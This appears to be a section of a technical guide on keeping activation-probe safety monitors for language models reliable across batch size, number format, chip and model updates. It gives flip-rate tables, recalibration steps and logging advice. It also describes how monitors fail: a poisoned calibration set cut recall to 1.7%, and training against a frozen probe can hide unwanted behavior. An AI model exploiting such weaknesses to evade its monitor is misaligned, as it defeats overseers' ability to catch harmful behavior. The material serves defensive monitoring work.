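Activations can change even if the weights don't, because computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Chips often add numbers in a different order when the *batch size*, the number of requests they process together, changes.

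*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested how much this affects probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. It used batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats: float32, which is the most precise, and the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16. The probes classified film reviews and spam messages.

In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the activations by about 0.5% to 1.3%. The probe's accuracy at the last prompt token never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in any setting. Because changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in overall accuracy, Khatri also counted how often the probe's verdict on the same example flipped.

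| Token the probe read | All examples | Same generated text | Different generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Most verdict flips happened because the model wrote different text. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and all the text after that token may then differ. Changing only the batch size gave a different token at position 20 in 25% of cases in bfloat16, but changed no tokens or verdicts in float32.

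Khatri attributes the flips to examples very close to the threshold, but did not measure how the flip rate varies with distance from it. The probes used an ordinary 50% threshold on fairly easy tasks, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive. Production systems also use larger and more varied batches than those tested.

Changing the chip had little effect in a separate test. Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two generations of Nvidia chips, the V100 and A100, and the false-positive rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value at any layer. An unsuitable number format, however, can make activations unusable. Gemma-3-4B's were too large for float16, so most of the saved values became "not a number" (NaN). A monitor should treat NaN as an error, because comparing it with the threshold could otherwise silently return "no alarm".

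### A maintenance routine

The table lists what should trigger a new check and how strong the evidence for each trigger is.

| Change | Check before release | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune, adapter or new model version | All stored cases | Measured by Duan and by Shire and Kim |
| Quantization | All harmless cases and a sample of harmful ones | AUROC measured by Duan; the threshold check is a judgment |
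| Chat format or default system prompt | All stored cases | Judgment, since no test separated this from other changes |
| Number format | Invalid values, then all stored cases | Invalid values measured by Khatri; the full rerun is a judgment |
| Chip, batch size or serving software | Harmless cases and cases near the threshold | Small effects measured on small models; the check is a judgment |

The stored cases should include enough harmless traffic to certify the threshold, hard negatives, and harmful cases of every type the monitor has to catch. If the monitor reads responses, the new model should write new ones for these cases, because the monitor will be reading that model's wording. The developer should also keep the old weights, or at least the old activations on a set of unlabeled prompts, because realignment is impossible without them.

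Only trusted staff should be able to edit these cases. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000 harmless ones and reset the threshold, the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

After an update, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Run the stored cases through the exact production setup with the old probe and threshold. Count false alarms and misses. In Shire and Kim's tests across many layers, counting alarms on stored harmless prompts identified 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC identified 2%.
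2. If the false-positive rate has moved, set a new threshold and measure recall again. Measurements support this repair.
3. If recall at the new threshold is too low, realign the probe or retrain it, then set the threshold again. Measurements support both repairs, but which to try first is a judgment. With valid labels, retraining is the more direct choice.
4. If the probe's scores could have influenced the model's training, run the independent audits before any repair. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behavior persists. A new threshold could hide that problem.
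5. Release the update to a small share of traffic first and compare the alarm rate with the old one. This step is a judgment, but it can reveal differences between the stored cases and current use.

For every alarm, the system should log the following:

- the versions of the model, adapter, probe, aggregation rule and threshold
- the exact tokens, including the system prompt, tool results and everything the model generated
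- the score before the sigmoid and the position that triggered the alarm
- the number format, batch size, chip type and software version

To reproduce an alarm, an investigator should feed the saved tokens back through the same model rather than ask it to write the response again, since Khatri found that verdicts rarely flipped when the text was the same. The replayed score may still differ slightly. Replaying a few hundred ordinary exchanges at several batch sizes shows how large a difference to expect, and a difference larger than that probably means the log or the setup is wrong.
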